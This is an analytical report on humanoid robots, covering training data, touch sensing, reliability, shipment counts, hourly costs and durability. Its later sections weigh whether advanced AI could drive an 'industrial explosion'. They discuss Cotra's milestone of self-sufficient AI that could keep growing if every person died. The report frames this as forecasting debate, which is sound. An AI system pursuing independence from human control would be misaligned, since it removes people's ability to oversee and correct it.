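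His preferred solution is to put robots to work on narrow tasks and save the data. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting packages. More robots could close the gap quickly. At 20 hours a day, 10,000 robots would collect about 8,300 years of data per year and reach 100,000 years of data in 12 years. With 100,000 robots, it would take about 14 months.

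Companies will not buy so many robots until the robots are useful, but robots may need the data to become useful. Much of the data would also be repetitive. Twenty-two years of package sorting data is more than 20 times as much as the largest teleoperated dataset, but it doesn't cover other tasks, such as making a bed.

The strongest reason to think 100,000 years is too pessimistic a target is that robots don't have to start from nothing. A vision-language model already encodes what a dishwasher is for, so robot data is needed mainly for learning movement. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of additional data for most of its difficult household tasks. It also used data from other robots to get industrial arms to fold T-shirts, which suggests that data from different machines can count towards the same total.

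### Whether more data reliably helps

Developers can predict fairly well how much a given increase in data and computing will reduce a language model's errors. That gave them the confidence to spend billions on training. If robots improved as predictably, developers could mostly close the data gap by spending more money.

One of Physical Intelligence's customers reports that robots have become clearly faster and more reliable with each of three model generations, with no sign that progress is slowing, although people still step in remotely. Physical Intelligence has also found that robots get better at learning from videos of people as their models are trained at larger scale, which matters because human video is far more plentiful than robot data.

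These results show improvement, but they don't establish a predictable relationship between data and performance, because model design and training methods also change with each generation. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to keep everything else fixed and measure success on the same tasks with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours of data.

Harder conditions can also require much more data. DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time in an easy version of the task after training on 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% of the time in a messier version after training on 3,000. The real world is much messier than a laboratory, so a reliable household robot could need much more data than these results suggest.

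### Hands and touch

Brooks argues that most companies are collecting the wrong data, so collecting more of it will not produce dexterous robots. He has worked on robots for decades, and his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots.

He points out that engineers had already found a good way to represent the raw signal in the areas where learning from large amounts of data has worked best. Speech recognition splits sound into frequency bands, a method that grew out of telephone engineering. Image recognition uses networks that treat a cat the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Language models divide text into tokens. Nobody has developed an equivalent for touch, because people have never had a technology to record it, transmit it and play it back.

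Human hands also sense touch in great detail. A hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Researchers have found 15 families of nerve cells involved in touch, some of which detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

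According to Brooks, a video of someone's hands leaves all of this out. Teleoperation records little more, since operators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. Holson also lists the lack of force feedback at the wrist as a limit of teleoperated training, along with poor control of individual fingers and a precision of only one to three centimetres. Folding towels works well because it doesn't require force feedback, control of individual fingers or finer precision.

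Holson has since changed his mind about part of this. In 2025 he proposed a set of household challenges, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, that he expected to require new abilities. Physical Intelligence's robots completed many of them within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought some tasks needed force sensors, but the company's robots had none.

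This is good evidence that vision can replace touch for more tasks than Brooks's argument suggests. A robot can see through its camera that a key has not gone in, and try again. Even the match experiment supports this to some extent, because the woman lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, although she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and arm.

However, the robots succeeded at these challenges only about half the time, and were much slower than people. Vision alone may be enough to do a delicate task some of the time, but people rely on touch to do it quickly and reliably. Cameras also help little when the hand blocks the view, as it often does inside a PC case or a full cupboard.

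The light bulb results fit this explanation. The same robot could unscrew a bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time. A person screwing in a bulb lines up the thread partly by feel, but a bulb already in place only needs to be turned. DeepMind's results don't show why the robot failed, though, so poor vision or too little training could also explain the failures.

Some developers have started to record touch. Brooks describes an MIT system in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand and controls the robot's fingers with their own. The robot's fingers have touch sensors, so the recordings combine movement and touch. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 uses a Chinese dataset with 5,000 hours of manipulation to give different robots a shared sense of touch. If that is right, Brooks's claim that companies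 are ignoring touch is becoming outdated. But 5,000 hours is only about seven months of continuous recording, and it is unclear how much the data contributed to the results.

### Why 99% is not enough

Success at a single movement can hide how unreliable a robot is over a whole job. If a job has n steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, then

**chance of finishing the job = pⁿ**

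Suppose a robot has to clear up after dinner. It picks up each plate, scrapes it, opens the dishwasher, finds a free slot and so on, for 100 steps in total. At 99% per step, it would finish without a failure only 37% of the time:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 13% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

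To finish the whole job 99% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each step 99.99% of the time. Going from 99% to 99.99% means making one hundredth as many errors, so the last few percentage points can take longer to gain than all the earlier ones.

The formula underestimates how often robots that can correct their mistakes will succeed. If the robot notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, only one step in 1,000 fails for good, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Software agents get the same advantage from being able to test their work. DeepMind says that Apollo 2 corrected gaps in the trays by itself, and Figure's package robot also recovered from difficulties.

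But a robot can only correct errors it notices. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model that DeepMind released in July, identified the moment to stop or finish an action 91% of the time. When it had to choose which of five ranges described a task's progress, it was right only 57% of the time. Some physical errors, such as breaking a glass or burning an onion, also can't be undone the way a change to code can.

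The type of job matters as much as the success rate. Folding 850 napkins is 850 separate jobs, so a success rate of 99.4% leaves about five napkins badly folded and doesn't affect the rest. Each package that Ambi's machines handle is also a separate job. By Goldberg's figure, the machines took about 200,000 hours to handle 100 million packages, or 500 per hour. At that rate, dropping three packages per hour would mean a success rate of 99.4%, which a warehouse can easily tolerate if someone is there to pick them up.

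Mistakes are much harder to tolerate in a home than in a factory. If a robot handles 30 glasses and plates per day and drops 1% of them, it breaks something about every three days. There is no technician nearby, and the owner would probably get tired of helping long before the robot had saved much time. Robots could therefore be good enough for factories years before they are good enough for most homes.

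### Brains or bodies

Teleoperation can show whether software or hardware limits a robot. If a person can do a task by operating the robot, but the robot cannot do it alone, its body is good enough and it lacks the software. Developers train robots mostly on demonstrations by operators, so nearly every task a robot has learned this way is one its body can do.

By this test, software is the main obstacle for most of the tasks robots have attempted in the lab. The air fryer result is the clearest example, because success rose from 5% to 95% with no change to the robot. Physical Intelligence's household challenges also support this, since its simple grippers could do much more than Holson expected. DeepMind's grippers also did well at precise insertion, while its humanoid with elaborate five-fingered hands struggled to close a bag. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that grippers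 are better, but it does show that elaborate hands alone don't make a robot dexterous.

The test is less informative when an operator fails, because the robot's hands might be too weak or clumsy, or the operator might be unable to feel what the hands are doing. Touch involves both hardware and software, because a robot needs sensors in its fingers and a model that has learned to use them.

Some tasks are also limited by the robot's body. Loki's cleaning robot cannot close a trash bag because it has only one arm. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours per charge. Brooks says that no one has made hands with jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial work, which is why factories still mostly use suction cups and two-fingered grippers. Factories need hands to last for years at an acceptable repair cost, not just for an hour-long demonstration.

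Software therefore seems to be the main reason that robots can do so few tasks today, but hardware could become the main obstacle once they can do more. Companies could make this much easier to judge by publishing how often human operators succeed at the same tasks when they control the same robots. If operators succeed 98% of the time at screwing in a light bulb and the model succeeds 36% of the time, better software could close most of the gap. If operators succeed only 40% of the time, the robot needs better hands or a better sense of touch.

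## How fast robots can be built and what they cost to run

Makers have built few humanoid robots so far, with estimates of 2025 shipments ranging from 7,000 to 20,000. The low figure comes from *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. The high figure, which CNMRA reports, comes from a Chinese industry alliance and covers only Chinese makers. Three other estimates fall in between. The research firm Omdia estimates 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000, and *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026) quotes the bank UBS's estimate of 18,600.

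Much of the gap comes from small robots. The federation counts only humanoids that are taller than 140 centimetres and are for commercial and professional uses other than research and entertainment. AgiBot, the Shanghai company that tops most of the rankings, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, but only 1,300 were full-size, according to CGTN (2026). The federation also includes only the sales that its sample of suppliers reports, and doesn't estimate sales by the rest of the industry.

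Research firms' counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 also differ. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports nearly 25,000 from IDC. IDC attributes about 13,600 of these to AgiBot and Unitree, which leaves about 11,000 for all other makers. Counterpoint attributes 16,700 to the same two companies and only about 5,000 to the rest, so the two firms disagree more than their totals suggest.

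Chinese industry bodies give much higher figures for the half-year. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites over 30,000, and Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites over 40,000. The industry bodies may define humanoids more loosely.

Counterpoint's newest figures for global humanoid robot shipments, in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), are over 16,000 for the third quarter and over 38,000 for the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives AgiBot's own production figure of 20,000 robots in total by September, close to the roughly 19,500 that Omdia and Counterpoint attribute to it since the start of 2025. This partly supports the shipment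 estimates, though only weakly if the two firms rely on AgiBot's numbers. Still, 50,000 robots a year is a reasonable starting point for projections.

### Who bought them

Few of these robots do physical work that a person would otherwise be paid for. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) says that more than 85% of the humanoids in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In the first half of 2026, Counterpoint still put entertainment, research and data production at over 60%, and reception and guide work at about 19%. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, which together came to about 4,000 robots.

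Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the same months. It presumably counts robots that greet shoppers or perform for a fee as commercial, which is reasonable for measuring sales but not how much labour robots replace.

Even the 4,000 robots in factories and warehouses are mostly there for trials. According to IT之家, Counterpoint considers both uses proofs of concept and attributes most of the third quarter's growth to places such as theme parks, shops and pharmacies. *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, as saying that carmakers were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids per plant. She added that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies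 generating training data with them. Her remark is hard to reconcile with the federation's description of its 7,000 robots as intended for uses beyond research, so even the strictest count includes many robots that do no productive work.

If all 4,000 robots worked 100 hours per week at human speed, they would supply as many hours as 10,000 full-time employees, but their real contribution is surely much smaller. The robots that collect data may matter more in the long run, because they could help close the data gap that Goldberg describes.

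Conventional industrial robots are far more common. Factories installed about 542,000 in 2024 and over 600,000 in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number in operation at five million. That is more than double the number seven years earlier, which implies average growth of at least 10% per year.

### From 50,000 robots to a billion

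If makers build 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and output then grows by a factor g each year, the total built after n years, counting 2026 as the first, is

**total built = 50,000 × (gⁿ − 1) ÷ (g − 1)**

This gives the following dates:

| Yearly growth in output | Total passes 100 million | Output that year | Total passes 1 billion | Output that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2043 | 49 million | 2048 | 374 million |
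| 2-fold | 2036 | 51 million | 2040 | 819 million |
| 3-fold | 2033 | 109 million | 2035 | 984 million |

By Counterpoint's figures, shipments roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026, but tripling is much easier from a base of 16,000 than from 16 million. IDC's projection of 750,000 shipments in 2030, which Koetsier reports, implies that shipments will about double each year until then.

The disagreement about current shipments hardly affects these dates. If makers built 100,000 humanoids in 2026, each date in the doubling case would come one year earlier. The dates would come about two and a half years later if we counted only the 18% of robots that go to factories and warehouses.

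Robots also wear out, so the stock is smaller than the total built. If robots last five years, the difference is small while output grows fast, because most robots are new. If output doubles each year, the stock at the end of 2036 is 99 million, compared with 102 million ever built. If output grows 50% a year, 13% of all robots ever built have worn out, and the stock passes one billion in 2049, a year later than the total built.

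A robot's working life matters much more once output stops growing, because the number in service then levels off at yearly output multiplied by working life. If output doubles until 2036 and then stays at 51 million per year, the total built would pass one billion in 2054, but with a five-year working life the number in service would never exceed about 256 million. Keeping a billion robots in service takes 200 million new ones every year if they last five years, or 100 million if they last ten. For comparison, the world builds roughly 90 million motor vehicles per year.

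Few complex products have sustained such growth for long. American factories raised their output of military aircraft from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944. That growth, equivalent to doubling every year, lasted only four years and required wartime government orders and car companies that converted their plants. World sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, grew about 50% per year, from roughly 120,000 in 2012 to 17 million in 2024, and battery makers had to expand as well.

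Electric cars are the better precedent for humanoids, because they started from a similar volume, sold mainly to ordinary customers and needed a new supply chain. If humanoid production grew at the same rate, the total ever built would pass 100 million in 2043. Production could grow faster than that because robots are smaller. A 70-kilogram humanoid contains about a twentieth as much material as a 1.5-tonne car, so even 819 million humanoids would weigh less than half as much as a year's output of cars. Simple robots already sell in large numbers. The federation counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mostly household machines, and sales had grown 37% in a year. But a humanoid needs dozens of precise joints, while a household cleaning robot needs only a few motors.

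### Which parts could limit output

An actuator moves each joint of a humanoid robot. It usually contains an electric motor, which spins fast but with little force, and a gear reducer, which makes the rotation slower and stronger. In some joints, such as knees, makers often use a screw that converts the motor's rotation into a straight push or pull. Suppliers must machine the gears and screws very precisely, because small errors make the joint loose and wear it out sooner.

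If a humanoid has 28 joints, not counting its hands, the 50,000 built in 2026 would need 1.4 million actuators, and building one million per year would take 28 million. That is nearly eight times the number used in the 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2025, which needed about 3.6 million at a typical six joints each. Most humanoid actuators can be smaller and less accurate than those in an industrial arm, and so easier to produce, but suppliers would still have to add a lot of machinery for grinding screws and cutting gears.

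Hands could be harder still, because a jointed hand packs many small actuators into a tight space and gets hit more than any other part. If Brooks is right that nobody makes such hands durable enough for industrial work, owners would have to replace them several times during a robot's life, and suppliers would have to make many more hands than new robots need.

Magnet supply could limit production at higher volumes. The motors use strong rare-earth magnets, and most of the world's supply comes from China. At two kilograms per robot, 51 million robots would need about 100,000 tonnes of magnets, a large share of the few hundred thousand tonnes the world makes each year. Batteries are a smaller problem. At two kilowatt-hours per robot, the same number of robots would need about as much battery capacity as 1.7 million electric cars.

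None of these parts seems to be holding back production yet. Phyllis Wang, an analyst at UBS, expects every maker to need ball screws, gear reducers, dexterous hands and AI chips, but says "the bottleneck now is the product itself". She thinks production could grow quickly once robots do what customers need (Zhang, 2026, *Repeat Purchase Rate Is Top Indicator to Evaluate Humanoid Robot Industry*).

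Figures for the Chinese maker UBTECH fit this view. UBTECH planned capacity for 10,000 robots in 2026, but Counterpoint's market shares imply that it had shipped only about 4,100 by the end of September. Some of that capacity may have become available late in the year, though.

Planned capacity is a poor guide to future output. Wang says Tesla plans a line for one million robots, with production starting at the end of 2026, and Boston Dynamics plans capacity for 30,000 in 2028. Tesla's line could build 20 times as many humanoids as all makers combined built in 2026. But IT Brief Australia, citing IDC data for 2025, reports that Tesla's robot was still in internal testing and that the American makers Apptronik, Figure and Agility Robotics had shipped only tens of units.

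Trade restrictions could also split the market. Chinese makers account for at least 95% of humanoid shipments by both IDC's and Smart Analytics Global's counts. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI's house of disorder* (2026) reports that the United States has banned imports of Chinese humanoids. CNMRA's export figures imply that about 1,800 Chinese humanoids went to North America in 2025. If the ban lasts, American customers will depend on makers that are several doublings behind their Chinese rivals in production.

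### The cost of an hour's work

Employers will buy robots in large numbers only if the robots do the work for less than people do. The cost of the amount of work a person does in an hour is

**cost per useful hour = (price ÷ lifetime hours + energy + repair + supervision) ÷ speed relative to a person**

Energy, repair and supervision add to a robot's cost for every hour it runs. *Humanoid robots closer to commercial reality* (Malinga, 2026) reports that IDTechEx, a research firm, expects the average price of a humanoid to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to about $37,000 in 2030.

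The table applies the formula to both prices, using illustrative assumptions. Unless a row gives a different value, the robot runs 5,000 hours per year (100 hours per week) for five years and uses ten cents of electricity per hour. Repairs cost 10% of the robot's price each year, and one operator, who costs $30 per hour, looks after 20 robots.

| Case | Price per hour | Energy | Repair | Supervision | Cost at human speed | Cost at a third of human speed |
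|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 price | $4.60 | $0.10 | $2.30 | $1.50 | $8.50 | $25 |
| 2030 price | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.70 | $1.50 | $3.80 | $11 |
| 2030 price, 2,000 hours per year | $3.70 | $0.10 | $1.90 | $1.50 | $7.20 | $21 |
| 2030 price, one operator for two robots | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.70 | $15.00 | $17.30 | $52 |
| 2030 price, robot lasts one year | $7.40 | $0.10 | $0.70 | $1.50 | $9.70 | $29 |
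| 2030 price, $1,000 repair every 100 hours | $1.50 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $1.50 | $13.10 | $39 |

IDTechEx says operating costs could fall below $5 per hour around 2030, which is consistent with the second row. But it expects this only in industrial settings that keep robots busy, and it warns against comparing the figure directly with wages. Running a robot for 100 hours per week also requires quick battery changes. IDC reports that teams at the 2026 Beijing humanoid half marathon could swap their robots' batteries instead of stopping to recharge them.

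Whether a robot is cheaper than a worker depends heavily on its speed. If a warehouse worker costs an American employer $25 per hour, the robot in the second row is cheaper as long as it works at more than about 15% of human speed. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, according to Rivière and Denain. At the fast end of that range, the robot costs $11 per useful hour, less than half as much as the worker, but at the slow end it costs $38. Where a worker costs $8 per hour, the robot has to reach almost half of human speed to be cheaper. Low wages may therefore delay industrial use in China, even though Chinese customers buy most of the world's humanoids.

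Prices seem to be falling faster than IDTechEx expected. Koetsier reports that IDC's average price for the first half of 2026 was just under $30,000, already below IDTechEx's figure for 2030. But this average includes many small robots for classrooms and stages, which are of little use in a factory. The average also depends on the mix of robots. Zhang reports IDC's 2025 figures as $440 million for about 18,000 robots, or about $24,000 each, so the average was higher in early 2026 than in 2025, although individual models may well have become cheaper.

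Making robots cheaper would help less than making them faster or more independent. In the second row, halving the price to $18,500 saves about $1.10 for every hour the robot runs. At a third of human speed, that saves about $3.30 per useful hour, while matching human speed would save over $7.

### Durability and repair

Repair is the least certain cost, because few robots have worked long enough to show how they age. The federation lists high maintenance costs among the obstacles to wider use. A robot that runs 5,000 hours per year for five years has to last 25,000 hours, and a joint that moves once every two seconds makes 45 million movements in that time. A car that covers 250,000 kilometres at an average of 50 kilometres per hour runs for only 5,000 hours.

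Repair costs depend on how often the robot breaks down:

**repair cost per hour = cost of one repair ÷ hours between repairs**

If the robot with the 2030 price works at a third of human speed, it can cost up to about $8.30 per hour before it becomes more expensive than an employee who costs $25 per hour. The robot itself, energy and supervision cost $3.10 per hour, which leaves $5.20 for repairs. If each repair costs $1,000, the robot has to work for at least 190 hours between repairs, or about two weeks. A robot that breaks down every week is more expensive than the employee, even though its purchase price adds only $1.50 per hour.

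This calculation leaves out lost working time. If each breakdown takes the robot out of service for two days, the owner has to keep spare robots or delay work. On an assembly line, one broken robot can stop many other machines, and the lost production may cost far more than the repair.

Frequent repairs would also require a lot of human labour. Suppose 1,000 robots each work 100 hours per week and break down every 190 hours, and each repair takes a technician four hours. The fleet would need about 530 repairs per week, which is full-time work for 53 technicians. A billion such robots would need 53 million technicians, unless robots could do most of the repairs. So robots cheap enough for a single factory could still be too unreliable to use on a very large scale.

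Rental prices may eventually be better evidence of durability than purchase prices, because a company that rents out a factory robot at a fixed hourly price and pays for repairs itself will lose money if the robot keeps breaking down. Counterpoint reports that renting has become an important business model for humanoids, and expects specialised platforms to maintain the rented robots.

Repeat orders are useful evidence because factory operators who have run robots for a year know how often they fail and how much help they need. Wang considers repeat orders from industrial customers a better indicator than total shipments.

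## Whether advanced AI would speed up robot production

If makers of humanoid robots start at 50,000 a year and double their output every year, they will have built 100 million by 2036. Some forecasters expect robots much sooner, because they think AI workers will take over the engineering and management that production depends on. Forethought calls the possible result an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories with little human labour, so physical production grows rapidly.

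The argument has four steps:

1. AI workers solve robot control and design better robots.
2. While robots are scarce, AI systems direct people, who do the physical work.
3. Companies convert existing factories, such as car plants, to make robots.
4. Robots take over the work of making robots, so output no longer depends on the number of people available.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in which AI could speed up physical production. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and the whole system of robots and factories copies itself about once a year using today's physical technology. Finally, microscopic machines copy themselves in days or weeks, though nobody yet knows how to build them.

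Copying once a year is no faster than the recent growth in humanoid shipments, so it would not bring the 2036 date forward on its own. But it is a reason for growth to continue once output is large and factories run short of skilled staff. Converted car plants would also let it start from far more than 50,000 robots.

### Better robot software and hardware

Robot makers already use AI to write some of their software. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026) describes a planned system that will write code and simulations for Unitree's robots, while people give feedback and assess the results. Unitree's founder, who has a commercial interest in the claim, says the company's robots could be cleaning rooms as early as next year.

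A much larger gain would come from AI that learns faster. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that once AI systems do AI research better than people, they could produce models that learn new skills, including controlling robots, with orders of magnitude less data.

This would nearly remove the data gap. If a robot model needed 1,000 years of data instead of the 100,000 in Goldberg's comparison, 10,000 robots could collect it in about six weeks.

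Faster learning would help less with durability. AI workers could design a thousand knee joints in a day and reject most of them in simulation, but a joint that has to last 25,000 hours takes almost three years to test at normal speed. Engineers can shorten the test with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they might then miss some kinds of wear. So advanced AI would probably solve control well before anyone could be confident that the robots would last.

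### People as temporary hands

AI systems could use cameras and earpieces to guide workers with little training through tasks such as installing a machine or replacing a motor. Robot makers could then expand without waiting for robots to staff their factories.

The world has enough workers to build a billion humanoid robots without using robot labour, though this would take a lot of hiring. If a humanoid costs $37,000 and half of that ultimately pays for labour, including the labour in its parts and materials, each one takes 740 hours of work at $25 per hour, or about 2,300 hours at $8. Keeping a billion in service would require building 200 million per year if each lasts five years. That would occupy 74 to 231 million full-time workers, or 2% to 6% of the world's labour force.

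It is less clear that AI can manage such work. In January, Cotra estimated in Planned Obsolescence that by the end of 2026 AI would have about an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party, and about a 20% chance of being able to organise a wedding with 100 guests. In her August follow-up there, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she could not tell whether AI could organise the party, and the wedding was clearly still out of reach. She expected poor reliability and judgement to be a serious problem in a real project of that size. Setting up a factory involves many more suppliers, and mistakes are much more expensive.

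### Converting car factories

The scenario *AI 2027* projects the fastest increase in robot production. In it, superintelligent AI designs new robots in 2028, and the leading AI company starts to buy car factories. The United States makes about a million cars per month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots per month. The scenario projects a million robots per month by mid-2028, including vehicles and specialised factory machines as well as humanoids.

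*AI 2027* compares an AI-led expansion of robot production to the Second World War, when governments had car companies make aircraft and tanks, and assumes that superintelligent planners would be faster. It also notes that a modern car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. A fully robotic economy might therefore copy itself in under a year.

A million robots per month is 240 times the estimated humanoid output in 2026. Reaching that rate in two years would mean doubling output every three months. *AI 2027* therefore assumes that robot production would grow roughly four times as fast as American aircraft production did during the war, or somewhat less if many of the million are simpler machines.

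The wartime comparison shows that car companies can switch to making complicated new products quickly when a government pays for it. But aircraft already worked in 1940, while robot makers still lack a general-purpose robot that works well enough to mass-produce. The comparison by weight is weaker, because a car factory can't build more car factories. Other companies make its presses, welding machines and computer chips, and they would have to expand too.

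TechRadar reports that Tesla has already converted an electric car line in Fremont, California, to build its Optimus humanoid robot. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says output could reach 20,000 robots per week by 2027. That is about 87,000 per month, close to the 100,000 per month that *AI 2027* projects from a tenth of American car plants.

But Musk also says that engineers are still changing the design to make it safer and more reliable, and that the robots struggle to do varied tasks on their own. So Tesla could have the production line well before it has a robot worth making in such numbers.

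If AI made humanoid robots useful, they would attract more investment in production, which could keep output growing fast for several more years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* notes that manufacturers have had little reason to build highly automated lines or improve their supply chains, because demand is so low.

### Robots that build robots

In September, UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, China, that uses the company's own robots in production. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) reports a planned capacity of over 10,000 robots per year, with one coming off the line about every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, less than one full-time shift works in a year. If its suppliers could keep up, the plant could run day and night and make over 50,000 a year, about as many humanoids as the world built in 2026.

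People still work alongside the robots, and UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work the robots do by themselves, which is the most important number for judging whether robots are building robots. MixNews also describes a Figure robot that helped make more than 30,000 BMWs over ten months in 2025. It placed metal parts for welding, which is only a small part of making a car.

If robots could do all the work, the time they would need to copy themselves is roughly

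**copying time = hours of labour in one robot ÷ useful hours one robot works per year**

A robot that runs 5,000 hours per year at a third of human speed does the equivalent of about 1,670 hours of human work. At 740 to 2,300 hours of labour per robot, it would take 5 to 17 months to do the work of building another. This range is consistent with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year, although it leaves out the delay while companies build new plants.

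The result depends on robots doing every task, including those in mines and parts factories. If robots can do only 90% of the labour, the same number of people can make ten times as many robots, but further growth requires hiring more people. If robots can do 99%, the same workforce can make 100 times as many. Robots could therefore greatly increase production long before they can do every task, but the number of human workers would still limit production until full automation.

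In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra explains why some people expect economic growth to accelerate sharply if that happens. For much of history, more people came up with more ideas, which improved food production and let the population grow further. AI systems and robots that make more of themselves could restart this loop. Physical limits would then determine the growth rate, so it need not stay at the 2% per year typical of rich economies.

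Sceptics reply that electricity, computers and the internet never pushed growth visibly above 2%, and that stories about rapid change always leave out obstacles. This is a strong argument against expecting a jump in growth from partial automation, but it is weaker for full automation, because none of those technologies could make more of itself without people.

### Cotra's milestones

Most definitions of advanced AI leave out whether it can produce more of itself. Cotra's milestones include this, and are based on what would happen to a sector of the economy if every person stopped working in it. Farm output would fall to zero, even with very good tractors, while a human-computer chess team would play better without the human. Cotra names three points between these extremes and applies each to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including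 chip factories and power plants.

| Milestone | Effect of removing all the people | Rough date for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls sharply, but not to zero | By about 2028 |
| Parity | Output falls less than it would if the AI systems were removed instead | About 2030 |
| Supremacy | Output rises | About 2031 |

The dates follow from the intervals Cotra gives in Planned Obsolescence. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She expects the same milestones in AI production to come later, and thinks they would depend mainly on putting AI to work in enough places and building enough robots and other machines for it to control.

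*ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a summary of Redwood Research's forecasts, also has a gap between research and production, with a median of early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity in both AI production and conflict. Nearly four years is a short time to automate mines, chip factories and power plants, even with millions of AI researchers helping.

Cotra's main milestone for production is self-sufficient AI, which *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines as a population of AI systems, with the machines that support it, that could keep growing indefinitely if every person suddenly died. The AI systems would have to maintain their power supply and repair their buildings. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years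 and is more likely than not within ten.

The milestone depends on where AI has been deployed as well as on what it can do. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots, but if people were still running the plant when they died, the AI might not get robots there in time. Cotra expects regulation, habits and physical obstacles to delay adoption in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, because AI companies are already automating as fast as they can.

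In January, Cotra gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. In the main path she described, AI far beyond human experts would simplify industrial production so much that about 10,000 existing humanoids or other available machines could be enough. Even the roughly 70,000 humanoids built in 2025 and 2026 would be very few for sustaining the world's AI systems, work that she guesses tens of millions of people now do.

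Her August review found that AI had reached task milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. She did not automatically raise her odds for the extreme milestones, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. The largest surprises were in mathematics, which has little bearing on mining or making motors.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

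The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks self-sufficient AI is much further away. In a debate published by the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, disagree by decades:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | | Less than 10% |
| Median | Less than 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | | 10% to 20% |

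Lee expects that once a humanoid prototype can do everything a person can, it will take another 10 to 20 years to get 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots into use. His first example of slow growth after a product works is Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch at George Mason University. Six years ago, they seemed to work so well that he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. He suspects that making them reliable takes a lot of engineering, that people have to maintain them, and that deliveries earn little profit. Waymo also has working driverless cars, but needs years to build more and get permission to operate in new places.

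Cotra replies that companies already make humanoids in the thousands or tens of thousands, and that poor software is probably the main reason they are not more useful. If AI fixed the software, it would immediately have many robots to control. She also asks whether a clear trend of doubling production should be extrapolated, as with solar panels and batteries. Lee agrees that manufacturing is predictable once a good product exists, but he does not think current humanoids are good enough for the trend to have started.

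Starship is weak evidence about the AI industry, because a chip factory can pay far more for a useful robot than a student can pay for lunch delivery. Waymo is a better comparison because its service is valuable and its owner is rich. It has still expanded slowly.

Lee agrees with Brooks that robots lack the touch and dexterity of human hands, but he thinks durability is an even bigger problem. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two per charge and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week is not worth using. Lee compares making robots reliable to Waymo's long effort to get from 99% to 99.99% reliability, which nobody could predict by extrapolation.

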